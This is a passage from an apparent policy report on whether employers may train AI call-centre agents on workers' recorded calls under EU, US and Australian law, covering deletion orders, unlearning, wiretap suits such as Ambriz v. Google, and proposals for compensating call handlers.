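In the worst case for call handlers, an employer could train an AI agent on their old calls without any right to do so, remove what identified them, and then lawfully use the agent to take over their work. A regulator could still fine the employer for the training. Whether the fine deterred anyone would depend on its size, and Budapest Bank's record fine of €650,000 may be less than a call centre would save in a year by cutting 200 jobs.

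#### Orders to delete data or models

Besides imposing fines, regulators can use Article 58 of the GDPR to prohibit processing and order a company to erase personal data. In Opinion 28/2024, the EDPB accepts that a regulator may order a company to delete the unlawfully used part of a training set or, if that is impossible and the measure is proportionate, the whole set or the model itself. An order to delete a model would be much harder to justify if the model were anonymous.

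The best-known precedent is a 2021 settlement between the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, and Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app. Everalbum had used its users' stored photos to develop facial recognition technology, and the agency accused it of misleading users about facial recognition and about deleting their photos. The settlement required Everalbum to delete the models and algorithms it had developed with users' photos.

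A similar order might be only a minor setback for the contact centre, which could keep the ready-made model it started from and record a few thousand new calls within weeks under an honest notice. If the regulator acted before the centre dismissed anyone, the call handlers would have time to bargain. If it acted afterwards, the centre would have to rebuild its AI agent, but the GDPR would not oblige it to rehire anyone.

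#### Removing one person's data

The only sure way to remove Niamh's calls from a model's weights is to train the model again without them. This takes less computation if engineers have divided the training data into parts and trained a separate model on each, because they then need to retrain only the model that used her calls. The combined system may be less accurate than a single model trained on all the data.

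Other methods adjust a finished model so that it stops reproducing certain material, but they may suppress the information without erasing it. Zhang and colleagues tested this in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025). When they used methods designed to keep the model useful, models retained on average 21% of the information the methods were meant to remove. That share rose to 83% after the models were compressed to 4-bit precision, a routine way to save memory. A contact centre that compressed a model after adjusting it this way could undo much of the correction without noticing.

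A company that spent months building a large model from scratch can reasonably cite the cost of retraining as an excuse. The contact centre's excuse is weak because its engineers would fine-tune an existing model on a modest number of calls, and could probably repeat that in hours or days. They could need longer to trace what they had already taken from Niamh's calls for other parts of the system.

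## The law in the United States and Australia

If the invented contact centre were in the United States, it could usually build the voice AI agent (use C) from its old transcripts without passing anything like the compatibility test. No general federal law requires an employer to state why it collects data about its staff, or to use the data only for that purpose.

Some states, including New York, Connecticut, Delaware and Maine, require employers to tell workers about monitoring (Bussewitz, 2026, *Your boss's monitoring app didn't just watch you*). These laws mostly concern notice, not what an employer later does with the data. Maine also bars employers from watching people in their homes or private vehicles unless the job requires it, but this restricts what employers can collect, not how they reuse it. Bussewitz also reports that university researchers tested nine common monitoring platforms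 by signing up as an employer and then logging in as a worker. All nine passed identifying details, including names and email addresses, to outside companies.

Illinois has something close to a purpose rule for biometric data. Under its Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, a company must tell a person in writing why it is collecting their voiceprint and how long it will keep it, and must obtain a written release before collecting it. Employees can sue over violations, and many have. But the act does not cover ordinary transcripts, and an employer may make signing the release a condition of the job.

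### California's test of reasonable expectations

The California Consumer Privacy Act protects "consumers", which it defines as residents of the state. It has covered employees since January 2023, when an exemption expired. The act applies to companies with annual revenue above about $26.6 million and to some smaller ones that trade in data. Other states' general privacy laws mostly exclude employees.

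Section 7002 of the regulations under the act is the nearest American equivalent of the compatibility test. According to Prighter's *Restrictions on the Collection and Use of Personal Information*, a company's use of personal information must be "reasonably necessary and proportionate" to the purpose for which it collected the information, or to another disclosed purpose that is compatible with the context of collection. The original purpose must also match what people reasonably expect. If a use fails these tests, the company needs consent.

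According to LexBlog, what people reasonably expect depends on their relationship with the company, the source of the information, how the company collected it and whether other companies are involved. The type and amount of information and the clarity of the company's disclosures also matter. If the company wants to use the information for a new purpose, it has to compare that purpose with what people expected at the time of collection and judge how strong the link is.

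The regulations give an example of each kind of link. Someone who asks for a service would expect the company to use their data to repair errors in it, a situation much like the Digi case. Someone who stores files in the cloud would not expect the company to use them to develop an unrelated facial recognition service. The resemblance to European law is deliberate. According to JD Supra, the state's privacy agency wanted some of its examples to fit with other rules, including the UK regulator's guide to purpose limitation.

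Coaching and the voice AI agent are more closely related than file storage and facial recognition, because both are about answering the same company's customers. But call handlers recorded for coaching would still not have expected use C, whatever the centre disclosed later.

The employer's best argument is that the act's list of business purposes includes internal research for technological development. JD Supra notes that a new purpose on that list is more likely to count as compatible, though the result depends on the facts. Building an AI agent is plainly technological development, but using it to take calls may not be. The employer could also point out that collecting employment-related information is a business purpose under the regulations, as quoted in Greenberg Traurig's *CCPA Regulations*. That helps to justify making the recordings but does little to justify each later use.

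Use C would probably still need consent for the old archive, but this is less certain than in the EU, and no Californian court or regulator appears to have decided a similar case. Consent would also be easier to obtain. As in Europe, it must be freely given and specific, but California's regulations do not presume that employees can rarely give it.

New recordings made under an honest notice would be easier still to justify, because the use would then match what staff expected. California requires no legal basis for using the data, so the centre would not face a separate balancing test. A company judging whether a use is proportionate must consider possible harm to the people concerned, and call handlers could argue that this includes losing their jobs. The regulations' example is the exposure of someone's clinic visits through location data, which is very different from redundancy.

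California law also gives the software vendor more freedom (use D). A vendor acting as the centre's "service provider" may use the centre's data to improve its own services. In one example, an email marketing company studies how a client's customers respond to its messages and then offers the improved service to everyone. A call-centre software vendor would say it was doing the same with transcripts. If the vendor instead took the transcripts for its own purposes and gave the centre money or a discount in return, that would probably be a sale, and both callers and call handlers could opt out.

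Only the privacy agency and the state's attorney general can enforce section 7002, so call handlers cannot sue over a breach. The agency has shown some interest in workers' privacy. In September 2025 it fined Tractor Supply, a chain of rural stores, $1.35 million, partly because the company had not told job applicants about their privacy rights.

### The risk assessments that California now requires

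Californian regulations that took effect on 1 January 2026 require companies to assess the risks of certain kinds of processing before starting them. One kind is using personal information to train automated decision-making technology, meaning software that replaces or substantially replaces human decisions.

The rule covers a voice AI agent only if the company intends it to make a "significant decision" about someone, which means a decision on financial services, housing, education, employment or healthcare. An agent that turns down loan applications makes such decisions, but one that reschedules deliveries does not. Management, rather than the agent, decides whether to dismiss a call handler, even if the agent is the reason for the dismissal.

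The centre might need an assessment for other reasons. The same rule covers training software to recognise emotions or verify identity, so it would apply if the engineers taught the AI agent to detect anger or to recognise callers by voice. Selling transcripts to the vendor also requires an assessment, as does using software that infers how well employees perform by observing them systematically, including through recordings. An employer in California may therefore have to assess software that scores its call handlers even if it doesn't have to assess the AI agent that will replace them.

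A company that needs an assessment must describe its purpose specifically, and "to improve our services" is not enough. It must also set out the benefits, the harms to people's privacy and the safeguards. The harms it may consider include the loss of economic opportunities. Call handlers could argue that this covers losing their jobs to AI, but only if the loss counts as an effect on their privacy. The stated goal of the assessment is to restrict or prohibit processing when the risks to privacy outweigh the benefits.

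Companies have until the end of 2027 to finish the assessment for processing that began before 2026 and continues. They do not have to send the agency any details of assessments made in 2026 and 2027 until 1 April 2028, and even then they send the full report only if the agency or the attorney general asks for it. By that April, an AI agent that went into service this year could have been answering calls for well over a year.

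### Wiretap claims over recorded service calls

Callers in California have a stronger legal remedy under the California Invasion of Privacy Act, a 1967 wiretapping law. Section 631 forbids an outsider to intercept a call without the consent of everyone on it. Section 632 forbids recording or eavesdropping on a confidential conversation without everyone's consent. Squire Patton Boggs' *Extra Large PII-zza* (2025) explains that a caller can claim at least $5,000 per violation without proving any loss. If each of the hypothetical call centre's two million calls were a violation, the damages would come to at least $10 billion.

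Most callers have heard a message saying that the company records its calls, so they usually object to the vendor whose software monitors the calls rather than to the recording itself. Forrester's *Privacy Advocates Come For Contact Centers* describes suits against companies such as Home Depot and Patagonia and against vendors including Google, Salesforce and Amazon's cloud business. The plaintiffs say that the usual message does not give callers enough information for them to consent to AI analysis, and that vendors used the calls to train their own models.

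Under section 631, a party to a conversation cannot be liable for wiretapping it, so a vendor's liability depends on whether it counts as part of the company the customer called. Some judges treat the vendor as an extension of that company, like a tape recorder. Others treat it as a third party if it has the "capability to use the user data to its benefit", even if it never does. Goodwin's *AI Voice Products Subject to California Invasion of Privacy Claims* (2025) traces this capability test to a 2023 decision, *Javier v. Assurance IQ*. Under this test, a vendor that could train its models on the calls would be a third party.

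#### Ambriz v. Google and the suits that followed

Misael Ambriz sued Google, alleging that its Cloud Contact Center AI wiretapped his call to Verizon's customer service (U.S. District Court, *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss*). The judge dismissed his first complaint in 2024 because the law exempts telephone companies and their agents, according to Top Class Actions (2025). On 10 February 2025, she applied the capability test to an amended complaint and allowed it to proceed. Google's terms of service gave it a conditional right to use the data, and she thought it would be illogical for the company to reserve a right to do something it could not do.

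Plaintiffs' lawyers then filed more than a dozen similar suits against makers of AI call-centre tools, according to *The Collapse of Capability Theory*. In August 2025 another federal judge in California preferred the capability test in a case about software that took orders for Domino's pizza (Duane Morris, *Northern District of California Allows CIPA Claims Against AI Pizza Ordering Assistant*, 2025). In November a third judge adopted it in *Valencia v. Invoca*, a case about a tool that turned customer calls into searchable transcripts and reports. The plaintiff there also alleged that Invoca actually used the data for its own purposes, so the judge did not have to rely on capability alone (Farley and Saladrigas, *Recent GenAI Class Actions Build on Early Successes and Break New Ground*, 2026).

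All three rulings came before trial, when a judge has to assume that the plaintiff's allegations are true. Plaintiffs later need evidence, which is harder to produce. In July 2025 the federal appeals court for the western states ruled against a woman who had used the chat feature on the Converse shoe company's website. Her evidence showed at most that the vendor could read her messages, not that it had read them in transit, according to Mayer Brown (2025). The court was deciding whether anyone had intercepted the messages, not whether the vendor was a third party, so the ruling left the capability test in place. But a plaintiff who can prove only what a vendor could have done will struggle.

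Vendors have also won on other grounds in 2026. In January a federal judge in Illinois dismissed *Lisota v. Heartland Dental*, a claim over RingCentral software that transcribed calls to dental clinics. The federal wiretap law exempts what a communications provider does in the ordinary course of its business, and the judge held that transcription and AI analysis were essential to the telephone service, which RingCentral sold as AI-powered. Farley and Saladrigas expect more plaintiffs to rely on state law as a result.

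In June a judge in California rejected claims against Papa John's and the company that ran its call centres, because section 632.7, a provision on mobile and cordless phones, does not cover computers that make calls over the internet. Loeb & Loeb's *Defeating the CIPA Call-Recording Wave* (2026) says the ruling "fundamentally shifted the defense landscape", but the firm writes for defendants, and the ruling concerned only section 632.7. The firm also advises companies not to depend on the ruling and to tell every caller clearly about the recording.

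Another obstacle is standing, the requirement that a plaintiff in federal court show a concrete injury. In July 2026 a judge dismissed *Thele v. Google*, about AI features in Gmail and Google's chat and meeting services, because the plaintiffs had not identified any personal information that the AI accessed. The plaintiffs have since amended their complaint (Bleicher and Landis, 2026, *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply*).

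Bleicher and Landis also describe *Thompson v. SoundHound AI*. The plaintiff called a Chipotle restaurant and reached SoundHound's voice agent. She alleges that the agent took her name and card number and that SoundHound kept the conversation to improve its models. The message she heard said only that the call "will be recorded". She sued in a state court, where standing can be easier to show, and cited SoundHound's privacy policy as evidence that the company uses conversations for its own purposes.

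Ambriz's case has not reached trial. In June 2026 Google asked the judge to dismiss a third amended complaint, arguing that its customers had told callers that outside service providers would use the recordings (MLex's *Google says amended US complaint in wiretap case still fails* (2026)). The plaintiffs replied that Google cannot rely on the policies of companies such as Home Depot and Uber to establish consent. Google filed its last brief on the motion on 10 September, according to MLex's *Google files reply in support of dismissing US wiretap case* (2026).

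#### Why callers sue and call handlers do not

Call handlers take part in the same conversations, and nothing in sections 631 and 632 excludes them. But they usually know about the software because they work with it every day, and their employer has probably described it in a monitoring policy. A caller who heard a ten-second message can more easily claim not to have known about it. Some call handlers have also signed arbitration agreements, as Meta's employees had. Few people want to sue their employer's supplier while they still work for that employer.

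The theory also fits use C badly, because no third party is involved when the centre's engineers train the AI agent on the centre's own recordings. A wiretap happens during the call, so a company that lawfully recorded a conversation in 2023 does not intercept it by training a model on the file in 2026. The theory fits use D much better, particularly if the vendor's software monitored the calls live. Even then, the vendor could solve the problem by giving up its right to train on the calls, or the centre could solve it by adding a sentence to its recorded message. Neither change would leave the call handlers better off.

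### Promises about how data will be used

American law protects people more when a company has made them a specific promise. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. In February 2024 it warned that a company may break the law if it starts using people's data to train AI and tells them only through a quiet, retroactive change to its terms of service or privacy policy. The warning was non-binding guidance, but the FTC has objected to such retroactive changes since at least 2004. That year Gateway Learning, which sold the reading course Hooked on Phonics, settled FTC charges that it had promised not to share customers' details, then rewrote its policy and rented the details out.

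An American contact centre that had promised to use recordings only for coaching would take a risk if it changed the notice and trained its AI agent on the old calls. The risk would be lower if the old notice said only "quality and training", because the company would have promised much less. Unlike in Europe, a vague notice may well help the company, so its lawyers have a reason to keep the wording short.

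The FTC mostly acts for consumers, but it has also brought cases over careless handling of employees' records, including one against the pharmacy chain CVS Caremark in 2009. It could therefore probably also pursue an employer that broke a promise to its staff. Employees cannot sue under the FTC's statute themselves, so they would have to rely on other law, such as contract law. Customers of the design software company Figma are bringing similar claims in *Khan v. Figma*. According to Farley and Saladrigas, they allege that the company changed its terms and then opted them into AI training by default.

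#### The voice actors and Lovo

*Lehrman v. Lovo* shows how much a specific promise can help people whose recordings a company puts to a new use. The plaintiffs, voice actors Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, alleged that they sold recordings through Fiverr, a website for freelancers, to anonymous buyers who turned out to work for Lovo, a company that sells AI voices (Judge Oetken, *Opinion and Order*, 2025).

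Lehrman's buyer said in May 2020 that the recordings were for internal, academic research. Lehrman asked for and received a guarantee that nobody would use them for anything else, and was paid $1,200. Sage's buyer told her that her recordings were test scripts for radio advertisements and would stay inside the company, and paid her $400. Some years later the two heard a podcast with an AI narrator that sounded exactly like Lehrman. They found that Lovo was offering subscribers copies of their voices under the names Kyle Snow and Sally Coleman.

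In July 2025 Oetken let the contract claims proceed. Fiverr's standard terms would have allowed the buyers to use the recordings for almost any purpose, but the actors had plausibly alleged that the messages overrode those terms. He also allowed a claim under a New York law that forbids using a person's voice for advertising or trade without written consent, and held that the law covers AI copies.

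The actors had less success with their claim that Lovo had infringed their copyright by training its model on the recordings. Oetken dismissed it because their complaint did not explain what training was, but he allowed them to try again. He rejected the claim that the copied voices infringed copyright, because copyright protects a recording and not the voice in it. Their fraud claim failed partly because New York compensates fraud victims for what they lost, not for what they might have gained.

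A claim under New York's consumer protection law survived because Lovo had assured its subscribers that they could use the voices commercially without restriction. Lovo's statements to the actors did not support the claim, since the actors had been selling to Lovo rather than buying from it.

Call handlers would struggle to repeat even the actors' partial success. Few ask for a guarantee before taking a call, and an employer's privacy notice is often either not a contract or a contract the employer can change. The New York voice law would help only if the AI agent spoke in a call handler's recognisable voice, which Kaewtawee and colleagues' telesales agent did not. A union or an individual with some bargaining power could still get contractual protection through a written promise that the employer will use recordings only for coaching.

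Lovo filed for bankruptcy on 27 May 2026, and Oetken paused the case the next day. According to Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors’ Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm’s Bankruptcy* (2026), the company estimated its assets at $245,224. If the actors win, everyone whose voice Lovo copied may have little more than that to share.

### Australia's rule on secondary use

Unlike the United States, Australia has a general rule on purpose limitation. Under Australian Privacy Principle 6, an organisation that collects personal information for one purpose (the primary purpose) may use it for another (a secondary purpose) only if the person consents or an exception applies. The main exception covers secondary purposes that are related to the primary one and that the person would reasonably expect. For sensitive information, such as health details, the secondary purpose must be directly related to the primary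 one.

A contact centre could plausibly argue that building an AI agent is related to coaching, since both are meant to improve how it answers calls. It would find it harder to show that callers expected this. In October 2024 guidance on training generative AI models, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), the country's privacy regulator, said a company would often have difficulty showing that people reasonably expected it to reuse their data this way. It advised companies in doubt to seek consent or offer a real chance to opt out. Corrs Chambers Westgarth, an Australian law firm, says that making callers agree to AI training before they can get a service might also be an unfair contract term.

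#### The exemption for employee records

The call handler's half of the conversation has less protection. Private employers are exempt from the Privacy Act for acts directly related to both the employment relationship and an employee record they hold. An employee record relates to the person's employment, and the act's examples include information about performance and conduct. A recording that a supervisor uses for coaching fits that description quite well.

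Whether the exemption covers use C depends on the words "directly related". Coaching, disciplining or promoting a call handler plainly concerns the employment relationship. Using the handler's calls to build a product has more to do with the employer's technology, and the employer would have to argue that replacing employees is part of its relationship with them. That would be an odd argument, though a tribunal might accept the weaker one that training the AI agent is just another way of organising the work. In 2024 the regulator read the words fairly narrowly, holding that the exemption did not cover an employer's email to staff about a colleague's medical episode.

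The exemption has other limits. It does not cover contractors or unsuccessful job applicants. It protects only the employer, not a software vendor that receives the recordings, so it would not excuse the vendor in use D. In 2019 the Fair Work Commission, the national employment tribunal, held in *Lee v Superior Wood* that the exemption applies only to records an employer already holds. A sawmill had dismissed a worker who refused to give his fingerprint for a new attendance scanner, and the tribunal found the dismissal unfair. By that reasoning, an employer would have to follow the normal rules if it started recording calls to train an AI agent, but might not have to if it reused recordings it already held. European law, by contrast, tends to favour new recordings over old ones.

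In 2023 the Australian government agreed in principle that private-sector employees should have more privacy protection, but its 2024 amendments to the Privacy Act left the employee records exemption in place. The amendments also created a right to sue over serious invasions of privacy, which took effect in June 2025. The exemption does not apply to these claims, but few uses of masked transcripts would be serious enough to qualify. From 10 December 2026, organisations must explain in their privacy policies how they use personal information in automated decisions that could significantly affect people. As in California, this covers an AI agent that refuses someone credit but probably not one that books a delivery.

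#### The I-MED inquiry

Australia's best-known case of reuse for AI training concerned medical scans. Between April 2020 and January 2022, I-MED, the country's largest radiology company, gave patient data to Annalise.ai, its joint venture with Harrison.ai. The data covered just under 30 million imaging sessions. I-MED did not tell the patients or ask for their consent. It argued that it didn't need to because it had removed everything that identified them.

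The OAIC's *Report into preliminary inquiries of I-MED*, published in July 2025, describes how I-MED removed identifying details from the patient data it gave Annalise.ai. I-MED scrambled names, addresses and patient numbers, moved dates by a random amount, grouped unusual patients into broad categories and blacked out text at the edges of images. Its contract barred Annalise.ai from trying to identify anyone or passing the data on. Annalise.ai still received personal information in a very small number of cases, which it reported. The privacy commissioner, Carly Kind, was satisfied that the remaining risk was low enough for the data to fall outside the Privacy Act, and closed the inquiry.

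The commissioner presented the case as an example of good practice but said this was not an endorsement of I-MED. The regulator never opened a formal investigation or compelled anyone to produce documents, according to OAIC's *Statement on closure of preliminary inquiries with I-MED, Harrison.ai and Annalise*. Its staff looked at samples the companies supplied. The regulator also did not discuss whether removing the identifiers was itself a secondary use, as European regulators would.

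A contact centre could copy most of I-MED's methods, but identifying details are harder to remove from conversations than from scans because people mention things like their former careers. Australian law is more forgiving than EU law because it treats people as unidentifiable if identifying them would be too impractical in the circumstances, and the OAIC gave real weight to I-MED's contract. A vendor that had never met Niamh, worked under a similar contract and received only masked transcripts would have a better chance of falling outside the law in Australia than in the EU.

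I-MED also handed over a similar number of diagnostic reports, in which doctors had written down what they saw in the scans. The software learned from those reports how to read an image, much as an AI agent would learn from a call handler's answers how to deal with a caller. I-MED said the software would assist radiologists, not replace them. The inquiry dealt only with patients' privacy and did not consider whether the doctors had any say in how the company used their work.

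## Whether workers are owed payment for the know-how in their records

The radiologists whose reports helped train Annalise.ai's software could have had two complaints. If I-MED never told them about the software, it used their reports for a purpose they did not know about. If it paid them nothing extra, it took their skill for free. Either complaint can be valid without the other, though people often treat them as one.

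The voice actors who sued Lovo say the buyers paid them but misled them about what the recordings were for. A higher fee would not have fixed that. Meta's employees could complain about pay instead. The company told them in April 2026 that it would use their keystrokes to train AI, and, as Carolan points out, it treated producing this data as part of their existing job.

The hypothetical contact centre could address the first complaint, at least for new calls and at almost no cost, by telling its call handlers plainly that it is recording them to build a voice AI agent. It could address the second by paying them, but a bonus would not excuse having used the old transcripts for an incompatible purpose. The GDPR gives people some control over data about them but no right to be paid for it.

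### A double shift in the same hour

De Stefano, a law professor at York University in Toronto, makes the argument for payment most plainly in a blog post, *AI and the hidden wage theft of automation training*. The post starts with the familiar humiliation of having to train your replacement. That used to mean sitting with a successor, writing down routines and explaining the exceptions. Now call transcripts, chat logs and keystrokes can capture much of the same knowledge while people work, so ordinary work also produces training material. This premise is hard to dispute, since Kaewtawee and colleagues made a sales playbook from recorded calls without asking the sellers to explain anything.

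De Stefano's second premise is that producing training material is an additional function, which most workers were not hired to perform. The third is that this function is unpaid, since hours and wages stay the same while the employer gets material for a future system as well as the usual work. The fourth is that this system may automate the job or reduce the skill it requires. He calls the result "a hidden double shift within the same working hour" and concludes that the law should treat the contribution as work and make employers pay for it.

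The second premise is the weakest. A call handler whose calls train an AI agent does the same work for the same hours. Wage theft normally means withholding agreed pay or not paying for hours worked, and neither has happened here. The employer gets more out of the same hour, as it would if a faster computer let the call handler take more calls, and nobody thinks the employer would owe the call handler extra for that.

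Unlike the AI, the faster computer does not usually take the call handler's job. So the argument depends mostly on the fourth premise, and the claim looks more like a claim to compensation for a loss than a claim to unpaid wages. This affects who should receive the money, because the people who supplied the know-how may not be the ones who lose their jobs.

One of De Stefano's examples fits the idea of unpaid work better. An academic editor was asked to correct the work of new "assistant editors", who turned out to be an AI system. Her fee was then cut, although she said that correcting the AI could take longer than editing from scratch. She could cite extra work she had done, which most call handlers could not.

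De Stefano accepts that existing law offers little help. In Canada, an employee can claim constructive dismissal if the employer imposes a substantial change to the job, but the employer can answer that the title, salary, hours and tasks have not changed. In the United States, where most employers can dismiss people without giving a reason, a worker who refuses to take part risks being treated as insubordinate.

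### Captured capital

In *AI and Captured Capital*, law professor Ajunwa (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by treating the data as property. She defines captured capital as "the coercive collection and use of worker data to facilitate workplace automation" and ultimately to displace workers. The data is captured because workers cannot really refuse, and capital because the employer can use it productively or sell it. One of her examples is the email of Enron's staff, collected in the investigation of the company's collapse. Developers later used it to train language software, including forerunners of today's chatbots.

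One objection to paying workers is that the employer already owns what they produce, since the American "work for hire" doctrine gives it the copyright in anything they write as part of the job. Ajunwa replies that copyright protects a finished product, whereas the data records the process of making it. The employer's copyright therefore may not cover a call handler's way of calming people down. But the employer still has the recordings, and the call handler doesn't own that method under copyright law either, because copyright law leaves methods unowned.

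Ajunwa also appeals to John Locke's theory that people own what they create with their labour, but she concedes that it is inadequate here because it would require valuing each person's labour, and the data is largely a collective product. Her better argument, which does not depend on anyone owning a transcript, is that workers are stakeholders who have invested something in the company and should have a say in how it uses their data.

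### What employers can reply

One argument against extra payment is that wages already buy the work and its by-products. When an employee's work turns out to be worth more than expected, the employer normally keeps the difference, just as it bears the loss when the work is worth less. This argument works well against someone who took the job knowing that the calls would train an AI agent, since that person could at least weigh the wage against the risk. It is less convincing for someone hired in 2016, when neither side had this use in mind. Some legal systems also require payment beyond wages for certain contributions. In Germany, an employer that claims an employee's patentable invention owes the employee reasonable payment on top of wages. A good way of handling complaints is not a patentable invention, but the German rule shows that the law can require extra payment for unusually valuable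 contributions without upsetting the whole idea of employment.

De Stefano concedes that employers have always learned from their staff. Managers have long redesigned jobs by watching people do them, and new employees learn from experienced ones. He answers that AI changes the scale and quality of what an employer can extract, and that teaching a colleague is a relationship between people. The point about scale is the stronger of the two. A new call handler who learns from Niamh can answer one call at a time and has to be paid, whereas a system that learns from her can answer hundreds at once. Still, the difference in scale does more to explain why the harm is greater than to explain why employers would owe workers anything at all.

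**Nobody can measure one person's share.** Ajunwa leaves this problem open and notes that the data may be worth most when combined. As with the compatibility test, leaving out Niamh's calls would probably make no difference to the AI agent, although the whole archive might save the centre millions. This is a reason not to set an exact price for each worker, but it isn't a reason not to pay them as a group. Companies share profits with their staff without working out how much each person contributed.

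### Whose knowledge an assistance tool spread

The study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues is the best evidence that workers' records contain valuable know-how. The software firm introduced its assistance tool gradually, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021, because it had a limited budget and only two people to run the training sessions. Because members of the same team got the tool at different times, the researchers could compare each worker's results before and after getting it, and use colleagues who did not yet have it to account for other changes. The data covered about three million chats and 5,172 workers, 1,636 of whom received the tool.

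The gain averaged 15% but varied widely between workers. The least skilled fifth improved by 36%, while the most skilled fifth showed no significant gain. Press articles often give the average as 14%, the figure in the 2023 working paper by Brynjolfsson and colleagues.

The pattern fits how the tool was built. Its developer fine-tuned GPT-3 on past conversations, labelled by how well they had gone, and gave extra weight to chats by top performers. So the best workers received suggestions based partly on what they already did. The similarity between weaker and stronger workers' writing rose from 0.55 to 0.61, on a scale where 1 means identical. The researchers regard this as only suggestive, because the topics of the chats may also have changed. The tool also linked to the firm's technical documents and had separate training in sounding empathetic, so top performers cannot claim credit for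 the whole 15%.

The weaker workers got something in return for their chats. When the tool broke down, those who had used it for some months still finished chats faster than they had before they had it, which suggests they had learned from it. Customers were also more polite to workers with the tool. At Alibaba, by contrast, Ni and colleagues found signs that a similar tool disrupted top performers' work.

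The best workers could lose money. Managers at the software firm estimated that performance bonuses made up 20% to 40% of a typical worker's take-home pay, and said it was common to raise the targets if too many people met them. A top performer whose chats helped colleagues reach the target might then face a higher one. The researchers had no pay data, so they could not check whether this happened.

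Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that where conversations become training data, "a worker's productivity also includes the AI training data they produce", and that employers may need to reward people for it. If the best workers start accepting an AI tool's suggestions instead of thinking of better answers, later versions will have fewer good examples to learn from. This is a practical reason to reward workers, and an employer could accept it without believing that it owes them anything.

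The study also weakens the claim that individual contributions cannot be measured. The developer had to decide whose chats to give extra weight, so it already had a rough ranking of workers. That ranking could support paying some workers more, though it would not determine how much more.

### People already paid to train AI

De Stefano cites a survey of American data workers in which 52% believed they were training AI to replace other people's jobs, and 36% believed they were training it to replace their own. It comes from *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the advocacy group TechEquity and the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA), which belongs to the Communications Workers of America. The two groups surveyed 160 people between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them.

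The survey was open to anyone who saw it on social media or heard of it through worker networks, so people with grievances may have been more likely to answer. The percentages also measure what workers believed, not what happened to their jobs. Most importantly, the respondents were mainly search raters, AI trainers and similar workers at contractors such as Telus and GlobalLogic. Their job was to improve AI systems, not to handle calls.

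The survey is therefore weak evidence about call recordings, but it is useful on payment. These workers already have what De Stefano asks for, in that somebody recognises AI training as work and pays for it. Yet their median wage was $15 an hour, and only 30% said they were paid while waiting for tasks. Recognising a contribution as work does not make it well paid if workers have little bargaining power.

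### Contact-centre jobs since AI arrived

De Stefano's fourth premise, that the training material may end the job, depends partly on how AI is affecting employment. In the United States, the number of customer service representatives fell by 130,180, or 4.8%, in the year to May 2025, while total employment grew by 0.8%, according to the Daily Herald's *US is starting to see heavy job losses*. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* reports that call-centre employment worldwide is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. It fell year on year in each of the latest eight quarters, after no such falls between 2009 and then.

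Centrica, which owns British Gas, announced in July 2026 that it would cut 1,300 contact-centre jobs because customers were moving to digital channels and preferred AI, according to Aletihad's *شركة تُلغي مئات الوظائف.. وتبرر* (2026). But *AI's effect on customer service headcount* (Gibson, 2026) reports that only 21% of the 275 customer service leaders surveyed by the research company Gartner said they had cut staff because of AI, by an average of 16.7%. If all the organisations were the same size, that would be about 3.5% of their combined workforce.

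The strongest evidence on the other side comes from the Philippines, where call-centre employment rose every year from 2016 to 2025 and nearly doubled to two million. Rogelberg (2026), in *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor*, takes these figures from an economist at the investment firm Apollo, who thinks companies are buying more calls because AI has made them cheaper. The data comes from an industry association that also represents IT companies, so it may include jobs outside call centres. Growth in the Philippines could also explain part of the American decline, if companies moved work abroad instead of automating it.

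Young people may be losing the most. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, describes research that found a notable fall in employment among early-career workers in jobs exposed to AI, including customer service, since ChatGPT appeared in 2022. Some young people will never have been hired, so there are no recordings of their calls and they would receive no payment for records.

None of these figures separates AI systems trained on a company's own recordings from systems the company bought ready-made. They support the claim that contact-centre jobs are at risk, but they don't show how much of a call handler's risk comes from the handler's own calls.

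### Four forms of payment compared

A calculation for the invented contact centre makes it easier to compare ways of paying. Suppose the centre pays each call handler €2,500 a month, close to the American average of $2,866 that Rogelberg quotes. The AI agent replaces 200 of the 300 call handlers, saving €6 million a year in wages, and costs €2 million a year to run. The centre expects to use it for three years and so to save €12 million after running costs. It agrees to pay out a tenth of this, or €1.2 million. The running cost and the tenth are invented, and the calculation leaves out taxes and hiring costs.

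| Form of payment | Who receives it | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Recording fee | Everyone who took a call in the archive, including former staff | €0.60 a call, or about €2,000 for a year's calls |
| One-off bonus | The 300 present call handlers | €4,000 each |
| Royalty | The same 300, even after they leave | About €1,330 each a year for three years |
| Severance fund | The 200 who lose their jobs | €6,000 each, or 2.4 months' pay |

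The recording fee comes closest to paying for the records themselves, but it is also the easiest to avoid, because a centre can train on fewer calls. At 60 cents a call, a training set of 3,000 calls would cost the centre €1,800. The roughly 40 calls that Kaewtawee and colleagues used to draft their agent's conversational style would cost about €24, so the fee would have to rise steeply for small, carefully chosen sets. The centre would also have to trace many of the workers it owed. Industry estimates quoted by Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that 60% of contact-centre workers leave each year. At that rate, about half the transcripts would be of former employees.

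Ajunwa's model for a licensing scheme is the 2024 agreement between the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and Replica Studios, an AI voice company. Performers receive a set rate for recording sessions and an additional payment based on how many lines the finished project uses. The additional payment is workable because someone can count the lines, but nobody can count how often an AI agent's answers draw on Niamh's know-how.

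A bonus is simple, and the call handlers keep it even if the project fails. It suits the paid volunteers who record calls specifically for training. But the 100 people who keep their jobs get the same €4,000 as the 200 who lose them.

A royalty is tied to the savings, so it answers De Stefano's complaint that the employer goes on benefiting from work it has paid for once. It also passes some of the risk to the call handlers. If the centre shut the AI agent down after a year, as many companies have done, each call handler would have received only about €1,330. They would also have to trust the centre's accounts, and the centre could attribute the savings to something else, such as a better website. A royalty is even harder to arrange when an outsourcing company employs the call handlers and its client makes the savings, as was partly the case at the firm that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied.

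The severance fund directs the money to those who are worse off. It isn't really a payment for know-how, because the 200 workers would have lost just as much if the centre had bought an AI agent trained on none of their calls. For the same reason, it avoids the problem of measuring anyone's contribution. The difficulty is its size. Six months' pay for each of the 200 would cost €3 million, a quarter of the expected savings.

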